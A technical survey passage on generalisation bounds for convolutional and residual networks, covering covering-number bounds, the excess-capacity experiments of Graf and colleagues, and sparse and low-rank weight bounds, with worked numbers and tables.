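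Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. The bound is small when random networks often fit the labels, which means the labels are simple for that architecture. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the actual error and ranked the three data sets correctly by difficulty. A standard PAC-Bayesian measure built from the size of the weights gave almost the same values for all three. Zhang and Louis calculate the probability by approximating the network as a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide networks. The bound therefore cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features a network learns during training, and it applies to a randomly drawn classifier instead of the trained one.

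## Two covering bounds for convolutions and their measured size, 2022

The studies in the previous section mostly measured networks after training. Graf and colleagues instead limited the norms during training to see how small they could become before the test error rose. They measure capacity by an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity, and define excess capacity as the capacity a network can lose without becoming less accurate. To measure it on a modern residual network, they needed bounds that handle both convolutions and skip connections, so they proved two, one based on norms and the other on the number of parameters.

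### A norm between the filter and the single weight

Both bounds use a (2,1) norm of the kernel. For each output channel and each of the k² kernel positions, we take the Euclidean length of the weights across the input channels, and then add up these lengths.

In the earlier layer of 64 orthogonal filters, with 64 input channels and weights of ±1/24, each filter has nine groups of 64 weights, and each group has length 8/24, or 1/3. The new norm is therefore 64 · 9/3 = 192, compared with 64 when grouping by filter and 65,536 for the (2,1) norm of the unrolled matrix for a 32 × 32 image. In general, the new norm is between one and k times the norm grouped by filter, and it does not depend on the image size.

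### Two covers from one count

A convolutional layer with W weights is a sum of W single-weight convolutions. Each takes one input channel, shifts it by one of the k² offsets, multiplies it by that weight and adds it to one output channel. Shifting a channel never increases its norm, because the shift only rearranges the pixels under circular padding and drops some of them under zero padding. A stride above 1 drops more pixels.

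Maurey's lemma, which approximates a weighted sum by an average of a few of its terms, therefore applies with these simple convolutions as the terms. Let b be the limit on the (2,1) norm and ‖X‖ the Euclidean length of all the layer's inputs on the training set.

1. Rescale each simple convolution so that its outputs on the training set have length at most b‖X‖. Including both signs, there are 2W building blocks.
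2. The coefficient of a block is then the size of its weight times the length of its input channel over the training set, divided by b‖X‖. For one output channel and one offset, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of these coefficients to the length of that group of weights divided by b. Over all groups, the sum is at most 1.
3. An average of m blocks therefore comes within b‖X‖/√m of the layer's outputs. For an error of ε we need m = b²‖X‖²/ε² draws, rounded up.
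4. The order of the draws does not matter, so the number of different averages is the number of ways to divide m draws among 2W blocks. This is the binomial coefficient C(m + 2W − 1, m).

The binomial coefficient is at most (2W)^m and also at most (1 + m)^(2W−1). Taking logarithms gives the two covers:

log N(layer, ε) ≤ ⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ · log(2W),

log N(layer, ε) ≤ 2W · log(1 + ⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉).

The filter (−1, 2, −1) is small enough to check by hand. With one channel, each group contains a single weight, so b = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The six building blocks are the three shifts with either sign, each multiplied by 4. Four draws reproduce the filter exactly, with the centre shift drawn twice and each of the others once. Four draws have 126 possible averages, and the two estimates of this number are 6⁴ = 1,296 and 5⁵ = 3,125. Twenty draws have 53,130, and the estimates are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ and about 4.1 million.

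The first estimate is smaller than the second when m is below 2W − 1, equal to it at m = 2W − 1, and larger beyond that. For a 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, the two are equal at 73,727 draws, where the permitted error is about 1/270 of b‖X‖.

The size of the second cover depends on the number of weights, as in the 2019 covers of Long and Sedghi and of Lin and Zhang, but the cover does not use a grid on the weights. It also removes the number of positions that Lin and Zhang had inside the logarithm, because shifting a channel does not increase its norm. The drawback is that, when ε is small, the logarithm of the cover's size is close to 4W log(b‖X‖/ε), while a grid on the weights needs only about W times a logarithm. This difference can double the final bound.

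### Comparison with the maximum-norm cover

In 2019, Ledent and colleagues had already avoided counting filters repeatedly by bounding the largest error at any position. Their cover uses the length of the longest patch instead of the whole input, and the norm grouped by filter instead of the new norm. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, the first difference can reduce the norm terms by a factor of about 32/3 and the second by a factor of 3, which together give a factor of about 32, the image width.

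This advantage disappears in a deep network, where the maximum-norm bound also includes the square root of the number of positions, here 32. For the layer of 64 orthogonal filters, with an input of length 1 and evenly spread brightness, both methods then give 192.

The comparison changes for other inputs and layers. If all the brightness is in one patch, the maximum-norm value rises to 2,048 while the Euclidean value stays at 192. Pooling over 2 × 2 windows after the layer halves the maximum-norm value but not the Euclidean one. If each filter has all its weight at one kernel position, the Euclidean value falls from 192 to 64.

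Graf and colleagues checked these cases on a trained 11-layer network. The new norm was close to k times the filter norm, so the weights were fairly evenly spread over the kernel positions. The patch lengths were much less even. The maximum-norm cover depends on the longest patch in the whole training set, and in the hidden layers a few outliers were far longer than a typical patch, which gave the Euclidean cover an advantage there.

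The logarithms and constants also differ. For the 64-channel layer, log(2W) is about 11. The logarithm for the maximum-norm cover also includes the numbers of images and positions, and is about 50 for 50,000 images if the weight and data norms multiply to 1. The maximum-norm cover has a leading constant of 64 for one layer, compared with 1 for the other cover, and the resulting network bounds have constants of 768 and 48. Part of the difference in constants may be avoidable, since Zhang did not optimise those in the 2002 theorem behind the maximum-norm cover.

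However, the maximum-norm cover depends less on the number of classes, which matters most in shallow networks. Graf and colleagues compared the two bounds on two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100. In the first three rows of the table, the kernel is as large as the image, so each filter has a single position. In the last row, the network has a 3 × 3 kernel and pools over the whole image. The norm factor is the part of each bound that comes from the weights and data, excluding constants, logarithms and the sample size. All values are geometric means over five networks.

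| Number of filters | Norm factor, Euclidean | Norm factor, maximum-norm | Full bound, Euclidean | Full bound, maximum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58,000 | 20,000 | 470,000 | 5.1 million |
| 1,024 | 380,000 | 350,000 | 3.5 million | 94 million |
| 8,192 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 13 million | 450 million |
| 1,024, with pooling | 1.0 million | 64,000 | 10 million | 17 million |

The maximum-norm cover has the smaller norm factor in the narrow network because of how it treats the 100 classes. Its norm factor is also smaller in the pooled network, by a factor of 16. The Euclidean bound is still smaller in every row, but in these two networks only because of its constants and logarithms. Neither method is better in general, and all eight bounds are enormous even though the networks have only two layers.

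### Residual blocks

Most bounds for convolutional networks before 2022 covered only plain chains of layers. In a residual network, each block sends its input along a branch of several layers and along a shortcut, usually the identity, and adds the two results. If g is the shortcut and h the branch, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ + ‖h(u) − h(v)‖.

Let s_ij be the Lipschitz constant of layer j in block i, and assume that the activations have constant 1. The constant of block i is then at most

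s_i = Lip(g_i) + s_i1 · s_i2 ⋯ ,

the shortcut's constant plus the product along the branch. For identity shortcuts, the first term is 1.

A fixed shortcut has no trainable weights, so it adds no functions to the cover. Its only effect is to increase the constants of the blocks, which stretch the data and any errors that pass through them. As in the 2017 proof, each layer's contribution includes the constants of everything before and after it. For layer j in block i, the contribution is

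C_ij = 2 · (‖X‖/√n) · (product of the constants of all other blocks) · (product of the constants of the other layers in the branch) · b_ij,

where ‖X‖ is now the length of the network's inputs over the whole training set and b_ij is the layer's (2,1) distance from initialisation. The factor of 2 arises because some functions in the one-layer cover may exceed the limit on the Lipschitz constant. We replace each of them by a nearby function that respects the limit, which can double the error.

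In *Why ResNet Works?*, He, Liu and Tao (2019) bounded the covering number of a residual network by a product over its layers. But they worked out how the layers' errors add up for only one network, and their bound builds on the 2017 cover for dense layers, so it counts each filter once per position. The lemmas of Graf and colleagues for compositions and sums apply to any arrangement of blocks. A similar lemma handles concatenation, which joins the outputs of two layers side by side, as in DenseNet.

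This example shows how the constants combine in a network of eight blocks, each with two layers and an identity shortcut, when all 16 layers have the same constant. The four values in the table are medians from the ResNet18 experiments below.

| Constant of each layer | Constant of each block | Product over eight blocks | Product of the 16 layers without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.64 | 52 | 0.03 |
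| 1.63 | 3.66 | 32,000 | 2,500 |
| 2.17 | 5.71 | 1.1 million | 240,000 |
| 3.05 | 10.30 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁷ |

The shortcuts roughly double the product when the layer constants are 3.05, but multiply it by about 1,900 when they are 0.80. With identity shortcuts, the product cannot fall below 1 even if every branch returns zero. Once the layer constants are small, reducing them further therefore lowers the product much less in a residual network than in one without shortcuts.

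*Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* (2023) and *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) avoid this growth with depth by relating residual networks to differential equations, with each block as a small time step. If each branch in a network of L blocks has a Lipschitz constant of a/L, the product of the blocks' constants is at most (1 + a/L)^L, which stays below e^a at any depth. The 2023 paper also requires the weights to change gradually from one layer to the next. An ordinary ResNet18 does not scale its branches this way.

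### The two bounds for a whole network

Dividing by the margin level γ gives C̃_ij = 2C_ij/γ. Let L̄ be the total number of layers, W_ij the number of weights in each layer and W the largest of these numbers. Graf and colleagues insert the covers into Dudley's integral and obtain a norm-based bound,

ℜ(F_γ) ≤ 4/n + (12 H/√n) · √(log(2W)) · ( Σ ⌈C̃_ij^(2/3)⌉ )^(3/2),

and a parameter-counting bound,

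ℜ(F_γ) ≤ (12/√n) · √( Σ 2W_ij [ log(1 + ⌈L̄² C̃_ij²⌉) + ψ ] ).

Both sums run over all layers. The sum H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) is about 11.4 for n = 50,000 images, and the correction ψ is always below 2.7. The first bound divides the permitted error among the layers as the 2017 proof does, which produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2. The second gives every layer an equal share, so the number of layers appears inside the logarithm.

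For dense networks without shortcuts, the first bound is the 2017 bound with a constant of 48 instead of 36 and with the rounding put back. The rounding matters when the weights have barely moved, because any layer that has changed at all adds at least 1 to the sum. With 50,000 images, one such layer with 36,864 weights makes the norm-based bound about 2. This loss is avoidable, because if C̃_ij is tiny, the initial layer alone is a good approximation to every layer in the class. The proof does not make use of this because it rounds two factors up separately.

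Apart from constants, the norm-based bound is tighter than the parameter-counting bound when L̄²C̃² is smaller than 2W. The largest layers of a ResNet18 have 512 input and 512 output channels and about 2.4 million weights each. The network has 17 trained layers, so the norm-based bound becomes competitive once C̃ is below about 130. The norm-based bound suits shallow networks because C̃ contains the product of the Lipschitz constants, while the parameter-counting bound suits narrow ones.

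### Published bounds on two trained networks

Graf and colleagues calculated these two bounds and ten published ones for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The smaller network has five 3 × 3 convolutional layers with 256 filters and stride 2, which reduce the 32 × 32 image to a single position, followed by a linear classifier. The larger one adds a stride-1 convolution after each of the five, giving 11 layers in total. Both fit the training data, and their test accuracies were 72.5% and 77.9%, respectively.

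All twelve bounds were above 1 for both networks, and so vacuous, with values ranging over tens of orders of magnitude. The two smallest were the parameter-counting bounds, the new one and that of Lin and Zhang. Even these cannot be informative for networks of this size. The networks have about 2.4 and 5.3 million weights, so 12√(2W/n), where W is now the total number of weights, is already 117 and 175 before the logarithms are included.

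The new norm-based covering bound was smaller than the 2017 one, as expected, but this architecture limits the gain. The strides reduce the number of positions where the filters are applied to 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 in the five strided layers. If the weights are evenly spread over the kernel, the new norm is about 85 times smaller than the unrolled one in the first layer. In the fifth, it can be up to three times larger, because it adds up the kernel positions separately. The gain would be larger in a network that keeps its full resolution through more layers.

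The bounds from layer peeling were mostly the largest, and they grew fastest with depth. Their products of Frobenius or row ℓ1 norms increased much more from 6 to 11 layers than the product of Lipschitz constants did. The comparison also multiplies these bounds by ten, the number of classes, because the original versions apply to networks with a single output.

Each theorem applies to norm limits set before training, but Graf and colleagues used the norms measured afterwards. A valid guarantee would need a small correction, which would make the bounds slightly larger.

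### Training a ResNet18 within fixed limits

For the main experiment, they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a data set with 200 classes. They set one limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant and one on its (2,1) distance from initialisation. Before training, they rescaled every layer's initial weights so that its Lipschitz constant equalled the limit.

Ordinary training soon pushes the weights beyond such limits, so after every 15th training step the procedure moved each kernel to the nearest one within the distance limit, then to the nearest one within the Lipschitz limit, and then discarded any weights outside the 3 × 3 window. The last two operations are the clipping and cropping of Sedghi and colleagues. One round at a time was again enough during training, and 15 more rounds followed at the end.

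A faster alternative shrinks the kernel, or its change from initialisation, by a common factor until it meets the limit. This moves the weights further than necessary, and the limits had to be looser to reach the same test accuracy. Imposing the limits only at the end of training did not work, because by then the weights were too far from meeting them.

The clipping method requires circular padding and stride 1, so the network reduces the image size only by max-pooling. In the blocks that double the number of channels, a fixed shortcut pools the image twice, with the second copy shifted by one pixel, and has a Lipschitz constant of √2. With three such blocks, the product of 52 in the earlier table becomes about 103. The classifier is also fixed, with its class vectors equally far apart. The published code, which Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) named *excess capacity*, sets separate limits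 for the first convolution, the blocks, the shortcuts and the classifier.

The largest change was removing batch normalisation. After training, a batch normalisation layer is a fixed rescaling of each channel, so the theory could include it. But raising a channel's standard deviation from 0.01 to 1 means multiplying the channel by 100, which makes the layer's Lipschitz constant at least 100. Limiting that constant would stop the layer from normalising. Treating normalisation as a fixed activation function does not help, because the map from a batch to its normalised version has no finite Lipschitz constant.

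Removing it noticeably increased the test error. The unconstrained network misclassified 24% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.2% for the tuned residual network in the experiments of Sedghi and colleagues. Training without data augmentation and with the same settings throughout also contributed to the gap. The results therefore describe networks well below the architecture's usual accuracy.

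For each data set, Graf and colleagues looked for the strictest pair of limits at which the test error was no higher than without limits. The table gives the median Lipschitz constant and the median distance across the layers.

| Data set | Limits | Lipschitz constant | Distance | Margin level γ | Training error | Test error | Norm-based bound | Parameter-counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
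| CIFAR-10 | none | 1.63 | 60.3 | 11.2 | 0% | 24% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 2.17 | 129.1 | 23.4 | 0% | 54% | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 |
| Tiny ImageNet | none | 3.05 | 287.3 | 24.7 | 0% | 62% | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | strictest | 0.80 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 6% | 21% | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | strictest | 0.80 | 70.0 | 1.00 | 36% | 52% | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet | strictest | 0.80 | 130.0 | 1.00 | 41% | 62% | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 |

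Networks trained without limits had larger Lipschitz constants and distances on harder data sets. Adding limits reduced the norm-based bound by factors of 56, 650 and 51,000 on the three data sets, and the networks were as accurate as before or slightly better. The bounds then differed across data sets by a factor of 5 instead of 4,500. Most of the extra capacity that training used on the harder data sets was therefore not needed to reach the same test error.

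The reduction on CIFAR-10 is close to what the formula predicts. With the median values for every layer and eight identical blocks, C̃ should fall by a factor of 60. The norms alone account for a factor of more than 600, but the margin level is 11 times smaller and offsets much of this. (Graf and colleagues chose the margin levels so that the networks with and without limits had the same ramp loss.)

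The parameter-counting bound fell by only 11% to 19%. Dividing every C̃ by 56 subtracts about 8 from each logarithm, which starts at around 40, and the square root halves the relative effect.

They chose the limits using the test set and trained one network for each pair. This is reasonable for finding out what is possible, but an improvement such as the one from 24% to 21% may be partly luck. Limits stricter than those in the table increased the test error, and did so faster on the harder data sets.

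### Networks with the same test error can still differ

To look for side effects, Graf and colleagues trained 25 networks with the CIFAR-100 limits and 25 without. The constrained networks had stronger biases towards particular classes. All but one predicted "chimpanzee" at least 100 times, which is how often it occurs in the test set, and many predicted it far more often. The unconstrained networks consistently favoured or avoided more classes, 32 compared with 5, but these biases were slight.

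The constrained networks were harder to fool with four standard attacks that use the gradient to find a small, damaging change to an image, as one would expect from their smaller Lipschitz constants. They did no better or worse against a fifth such attack or on blurred or low-contrast images. They were more sensitive to random noise, which surprised Graf and colleagues. Robustness also depends on the margins, which had shrunk along with the Lipschitz constants.

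### Excess capacity when every bound is vacuous

Even the smallest norm-based value, 1.8 × 10⁸, is useless as a guarantee. Since the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, reducing it to 1 would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as many images. Reducing the parameter-counting bound from 780 to 1 would take about 600,000 times as many, or 30 billion images.

The main finding is that networks exist with the same architecture and test error but much smaller Lipschitz constants, and that ordinary training does not produce them. This finding does not depend on the values above because it concerns measured norms and errors, and a better bound would not change it. The factor of 56 is less certain because it depends on a formula that multiplies worst cases over all the blocks.

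Graf and colleagues also argue that the norm-based bound explains more than the smaller parameter-counting one, because it is more closely related to the generalisation gap. In the table, it ranks all six networks in the same order as their gaps, which run from 15 to 62 percentage points. But the parameter-counting bound misorders only one of the 15 pairs, with values of 880 and 890. The bounds differ more clearly in how much they change, though neither matches the gap's growth. While the gap grows fourfold across the table, the parameter-counting bound changes by less than half and the norm-based bound grows by a factor of 250,000.

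The gaps shrank mainly because the constrained networks no longer fitted the training data. On CIFAR-100, the training error rose from 0% to 36%, while the test error fell by only two points. Strong weight decay can also shrink the gap in this way, but it usually raises the test error.

Graf and colleagues separated the two effects better by repeating the study with an 11-layer network without skip connections, for which they could use the same limits on both data sets.

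| Data set | Limits | Lipschitz constant | Test error | Generalisation gap | Norm-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 4.66 | 17% | 17 points | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 11.53 | 47% | 47 points | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.80 | 17% | 17 points | 6.6 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 1.80 | 47% | 43 points | 6.6 × 10⁸ |

Here the constrained networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the norm-based bound fell by a factor of 1,800 and the generalisation gap did not change. On CIFAR-100, the bound fell by a factor of 15 million and the gap shrank by four points. The two constrained networks had the same bound, but their gaps differed by 26 points. Without constraints, this network also had a bound about 100 times larger than the ResNet18's on CIFAR-10, but a smaller gap. The bound therefore tracks the gap in the ResNet18 experiment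 but does not explain it in general. This is consistent with the poor results for products of Lipschitz constants in the larger studies.

Graf and colleagues describe excess capacity as a form of compressibility, since the norms can shrink without loss. The non-vacuous guarantees of the previous section rely on a different kind, which requires the network to fit into a small file. When Graf and colleagues set the smallest weights of the CIFAR-100 networks to zero, the constrained networks could lose 20% of their weights and keep a median test accuracy of 46%, compared with 30% for the unconstrained ones.

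## Bounds that exploit sparse or low-rank weights, 2022 to 2026

The bounds so far make little use of the fact that a network can often lose many of its weights and stay almost as accurate. Parameter counts treat a weight of 0.000001 like any other, and norms do not measure how few of the weights matter. Several newer bounds try to exploit sparse or low-rank structure. This structure can come from the architecture, since a convolution connects each output to only one patch, or from training, which often leaves many weights near zero or the weight matrices close to low rank.

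### Layer peeling with small patches

Layer peeling did worst on convolutions because it multiplies the Frobenius norms of the unrolled matrices. In the earlier example of a layer with 64 orthogonal filters on a 32 × 32 image, the unrolled matrix has a Frobenius norm of 256, while the kernel has a norm of 8. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* replaces the unrolled matrix's norm with the kernel's by following one output position at a time instead of the whole layer.

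1. The output at one position is the kernel, written as a matrix, times a patch. Its average over the training set with random signs is at most the kernel's Frobenius norm times the length of the patch's signed average.
2. The patch covers k² positions. The squared length of its signed average is the sum of the squared lengths at these positions, so it is at most k² times the largest of them.
3. The position with the largest value has its own patch in the layer below, and the argument repeats from there.

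Each layer therefore contributes k times its Frobenius norm. As in the work of Golowich and colleagues, the peeling happens inside an exponential, so the factor of 2 for each ReLU and the choice among k² positions affect only a logarithm. For L layers with k × k kernels of Frobenius norms F₁, …, F_L, the result is

Rademacher complexity ≤ (1 + √(2L log(2k²))) · k^L · F₁F₂⋯F_L · b/√n,

where b is the root-mean-square length, across colour channels, of the brightest pixel position. (The last layer can use its spectral norm instead.) In the example, each layer contributes 3 · 8 = 24 instead of 256. Over ten layers this makes the product about 2 × 10¹⁰ times smaller.

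If the patches do not overlap and together cover the image, k^L equals the image width d. If the brightness is also spread evenly, b is the length of the image (as a vector) divided by d, so the factor k^L cancels. With overlapping patches, k^L can be much larger than d. Ten 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 connect an output to 441 pixels through 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different paths, and the bound grows with the number of paths. Here k^L is 59,049, and a 32 × 32 image offsets only a factor of 32.

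Nong and Ledent object to this explicit exponential dependence on depth. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, add that a product of Frobenius norms also grows exponentially with depth. If each weight matrix in an L-layer network has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the number of examples required grows like r^L, even though no layer stretches its input. Both objections apply to ordinary image classifiers.

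The proof doesn't use weight sharing, so the filters may differ from position to position as long as none has a larger norm than the bound allows. This doesn't establish the 2023 paper's conclusion that sparse connections, and not shared weights, are critical to the success of convolutional networks. Two classes of networks can have the same upper bound and generalise quite differently. Without sharing, a 3 × 3 layer with 64 channels on 32 × 32 images has 38 million weights instead of 36,864.

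### How close "almost non-vacuous" is

The abstract of the same paper describes the bounds as "almost non-vacuous" on simple problems. The evidence comes from small networks trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-5m, a collection of six million synthetic CIFAR-10-like images. The first network has four 3 × 3 convolutional layers and a dense layer, and the second has one more dense layer. Training fixed the norm of every layer except the last, to which it applied weight decay. The table compares the generalisation gap with ρ/√n, where ρ is the product of the layers' norms.

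| Training images | ρ/√n, five layers | Gap, five layers | ρ/√n, six layers | Gap, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.60 | 0.074 | 8.34 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 2.98 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.004 |

The full bound multiplies ρ/√n by a depth term, a factor for the patch sizes and the length of the pixels, b. In the five-layer network, the depth term is about 7.3. The patch sizes contribute a factor of 3⁴ = 81 from the four convolutions and a factor of 5 from the dense layer, which reads 25 positions. For colour values between 0 and 1, b is close to 1, so together these terms multiply ρ/√n by roughly 2,900. At 10,000 images, ρ/√n is 0.68 and the bound on the Rademacher complexity is about 2,000. The theorem also requires a network that fits its training labels exactly, and this one misclassified 3.5% of them.

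As the training set grew from 20,000 to 182,000 images, ρ stayed close to 65, so ρ/√n fell along with the generalisation gap. In Nagarajan and Kolter's dense networks, both the norms and the bounds grew with n. Explicitly controlling the norms seems to prevent this growth.

The paper also suggests that Jiang and colleagues found norms negatively correlated with test error because the cross-entropy loss keeps enlarging the weights after a network fits its data. This is at most part of the explanation, because they stopped every run at about the same training loss, which limits the effect.

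In further experiments on MNIST, ρ/√n and the generalisation gap both generally fell as the networks became deeper, and ρ/√n hardly changed as they became wider. The result for width is encouraging, but the one for depth depends on leaving out the patch sizes. Each extra 3 × 3 layer contributes a factor of three to the full bound, so the bound grows unless ρ falls by at least that factor.

### A claimed guarantee of 12%

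Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, makes a stronger claim: that Rademacher complexity gives a guarantee below 100% for a real convolutional network, with no explicit dependence on depth. The proof peels layers using the largest single value of a signed average instead of its Euclidean length. For odd activation functions such as tanh, removing the activation then does not introduce a factor of 2. Each layer contributes the activation's Lipschitz constant times the largest sum of absolute weights in any filter, or in any row of a dense layer. For an image with D pixel values and M classes,

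complexity ≤ √((D + 1)/n) · (product of the layers' factors),

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + (4M/γ) · complexity + small terms.

Some activations add terms to the first line. The example is a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, trained on 12,665 MNIST images to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The computed complexity is 0.00504. With γ = 0.5, the second term is 0.08 and the full bound is 12.1%, compared with a test error of 0.095%.

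These numbers are inconsistent. The first factor, √(785/12,665), is 0.249, so the layers' factors must multiply to about 0.02. Their product is also a Lipschitz constant when distance is the largest difference in any one value. Truong assumes pixel values between −1 and 1, so two images differ by at most 2 in any pixel, and no score can change by more than about 0.04. But to classify a zero and a one correctly, each with a margin of 0.5, some score must change by at least 0.5 between the two images.

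The likely cause is a missing sum over input channels. The formula for the second layer sums nine weights per filter, but each filter in an ordinary convolution over the first layer's 32 channels has 288. If the weights are of similar size in all channels, the corrected complexity term is about 2.6 instead of 0.08.

No choice of weights makes the formula useful on this task. A network that reaches margin γ on at least one image of each digit has a product of at least γ/2, so the complexity term is at least 2M√((D + 1)/n), which is 1.00 here. Adding the small terms brings the guarantee above 100%.

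A repaired version might still give a guarantee below 100% on an easy problem with two classes. The factor 0.249 comes from bounding the largest of 785 signed averages by their combined Euclidean length, and a standard bound on the maximum would reduce it to about 0.034. The guarantee would get worse quickly with more classes, because the factor 4M is five times larger for ten classes than for two.

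### Low-rank kernels

Ledent and colleagues start from the observation that training deep networks with gradient methods tends to produce matrices of approximately low rank. The effect is easiest to see without activation functions, where the whole network is one matrix A, the product of L weight matrices. The smallest total of squared weights that gives A a singular value σ is Lσ^(2/L), reached when each layer has a singular value σ^(1/L). With ten layers, this total is 10 for a singular value of 1 and only about 25 for a singular value of 100. Weight decay therefore favours a few large singular values over many small ones. Proofs for networks with activation functions exist only under special conditions.

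The Schatten quasi-norm measures this kind of simplicity. For p > 0,

‖A‖_{sc,p}^p = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + … ,

where the σ's are the singular values. At p = 2, the quasi-norm is the Frobenius norm. As p approaches 0, every non-zero singular value contributes 1 and the sum becomes the rank. (It is a quasi-norm because the triangle inequality fails for p below 1.) If a matrix has four singular values of 1 and sixty of 0.01, the sum is 4.006 at p = 2, 10 at p = 0.5 and 64 at p = 0. A small positive p therefore recognises a matrix as almost low-rank when its exact rank is full.

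The proof divides the singular values at a threshold τ. Suppose A has m rows and q columns, ‖A‖_{sc,p} is at most a, the inputs have length at most B, and ε is the permitted error.

- At most (a/τ)^p singular values exceed τ, because each adds more than τ^p to the sum. They form a matrix of low rank, which takes about (m + q)(a/τ)^p numbers to describe. A parameter-counting cover handles this part.
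- The remaining singular values are at most τ, so their matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of at most τ² min(m, q). A norm-based cover handles this part, and the logarithm of its size is of order τ² min(m, q) B²/ε².

Raising τ makes the first cover smaller and the second larger. Balancing them gives

log N(layer, ε) ≲ (m + q) · (aB/ε)^(2p/(p+2)), up to logarithms.

For a convolution, the singular values are those of the kernel written as a matrix with one row per filter, so each weight counts once. The Lipschitz constants s_i of the unrolled matrices enter separately. Let c_i be the number of filters in layer i, q_i the number of values in a patch, h_i the number of outputs, and σ_j the singular values of the kernel. With the same p in every layer and reference weights of zero, the main term of the generalisation gap is of order √(L/n) · (L/γ)^(p/(p+2)) times the square root of

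Σᵢ (B s₁⋯s_L)^(2p/(p+2)) · (Σⱼ (σ_j/s_i)^p)^(2/(p+2)) · (c_i + q_i) · h_i^(p/(p+2)).

For the last layer, 1 replaces h_i. The theorem allows a different p for each layer and holds for all choices of p at once, so we can pick the best values after training.

After the square root, the product of Lipschitz constants has the exponent p/(p + 2). For ten layers with constant 2, the product is 1,024, which contributes a factor of 10 at p = 1 and less than 2 at p = 0.2. At p = 0, the product appears only in logarithms, and the effective parameter count of layer i is (c_i + q_i) times its rank. A 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has c_i + q_i = 640, so a kernel of rank 10 counts as 6,400 parameters instead of 36,864. From rank 58 upwards, counting all the weights gives a smaller number.

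A separate term of order √(L³/n) reaches 1 at 37 layers for 50,000 images, although a simpler proof removes it when every p is 0. Ledent and colleagues list more serious limits. The theorem depends on low-rank weights, whereas most research on the phenomenon finds low-rank activations, a closely related but different property. Small networks and small layers are not always close to low rank, and the bounds are still vacuous for large networks.

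### Few large weights and many small ones

Nong and Ledent apply the same idea to individual weights instead of singular values. Their measure is ‖A‖_p^p, the sum of |w|^p over all weights w of the layer, with p between 0 and 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the number of non-zero weights. They again split each layer's weights at a threshold τ. At most (‖A‖_p/τ)^p weights are larger than τ in absolute value, and they count these. The remaining weights together have a Frobenius norm of at most τ times the square root of the number of weights, and for these they use Zhang's norm-based cover from 2002.

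A layer can have one kind of structure without the other. Suppose each filter in the 64-channel layer has non-zero weights on only one input channel, a different one for each filter. The kernel then has 576 non-zero weights but full rank, so the count is 576 in the weight-sparse bound and 40,960 in the rank-sparse bound. If instead all filters are multiples of one dense filter, the rank is 1, and the count is 36,864 in the weight-sparse bound and 640 in the rank-sparse bound.

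Suppose that in the same layer 1,000 weights have size 0.1 and the other 35,864 have size 0.001. Suppose also that every patch has length at most 1 and that each output may have an error of up to 0.1. Any threshold between 0.001 and 0.1 separates the large weights from the small ones.

The large weights contribute 1,000. The small ones have a squared Frobenius norm of 0.036, so Zhang's theorem, with half the permitted error, gives them 36 · 0.036/0.05², or about 516. The total of 1,516 is then multiplied by logarithmic factors. These factors are large because a cover has to specify which weights are large, which takes about log 36,864 = 10.5 for each, and because the norm-based part includes the number of patches. The last column of the table includes these factors for 50,000 images with 1,024 positions each.

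| Cover of the layer | Size before logarithms | Logarithm of the covering number |
|---|---|---|
| Grid over all weights | 36,864 | 168,000 |
| Norm-based cover of all weights | 36,100 | 1 million |
| Separate covers for large and small weights | 1,516 | 32,000 |
| Formula with ‖A‖_p, best p | 31,000 | 1 million |

Separating the weights gives an advantage over a plain grid of a factor of 24, which the logarithms reduce to a factor of 5. In the last row, the published formula loses most of this gain even at its best p, about 0.6, because it depends on the weights only through ‖A‖_p and must hold for the worst set of weights with that value. A theorem stated directly in terms of the number of large weights and the norm of the rest would keep the gain. The loss also disappears if pruning sets the small weights to exactly zero, because letting p approach 0 then gives 1,000.

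### The convolutional theorem and its limit

For a whole convolutional network with the same p in every layer, Nong and Ledent bound the gap, up to logarithms and a smaller term, by

√(L/n) · γ^(−p/(p+2)) · ( Σᵢ [ B · V_i · ‖A_i‖_p · (product of s_j over all other layers) ]^(2p/(3p+2)) )^((3p+2)/(2p+4)).

A_i is the kernel, so each shared weight counts once. The Fourier method and Gram iteration compute the s_j, which are again the spectral norms of the unrolled matrices. V_i is the number of filters times √(patch size × positions after pooling), except in the last layer, where it is smaller.

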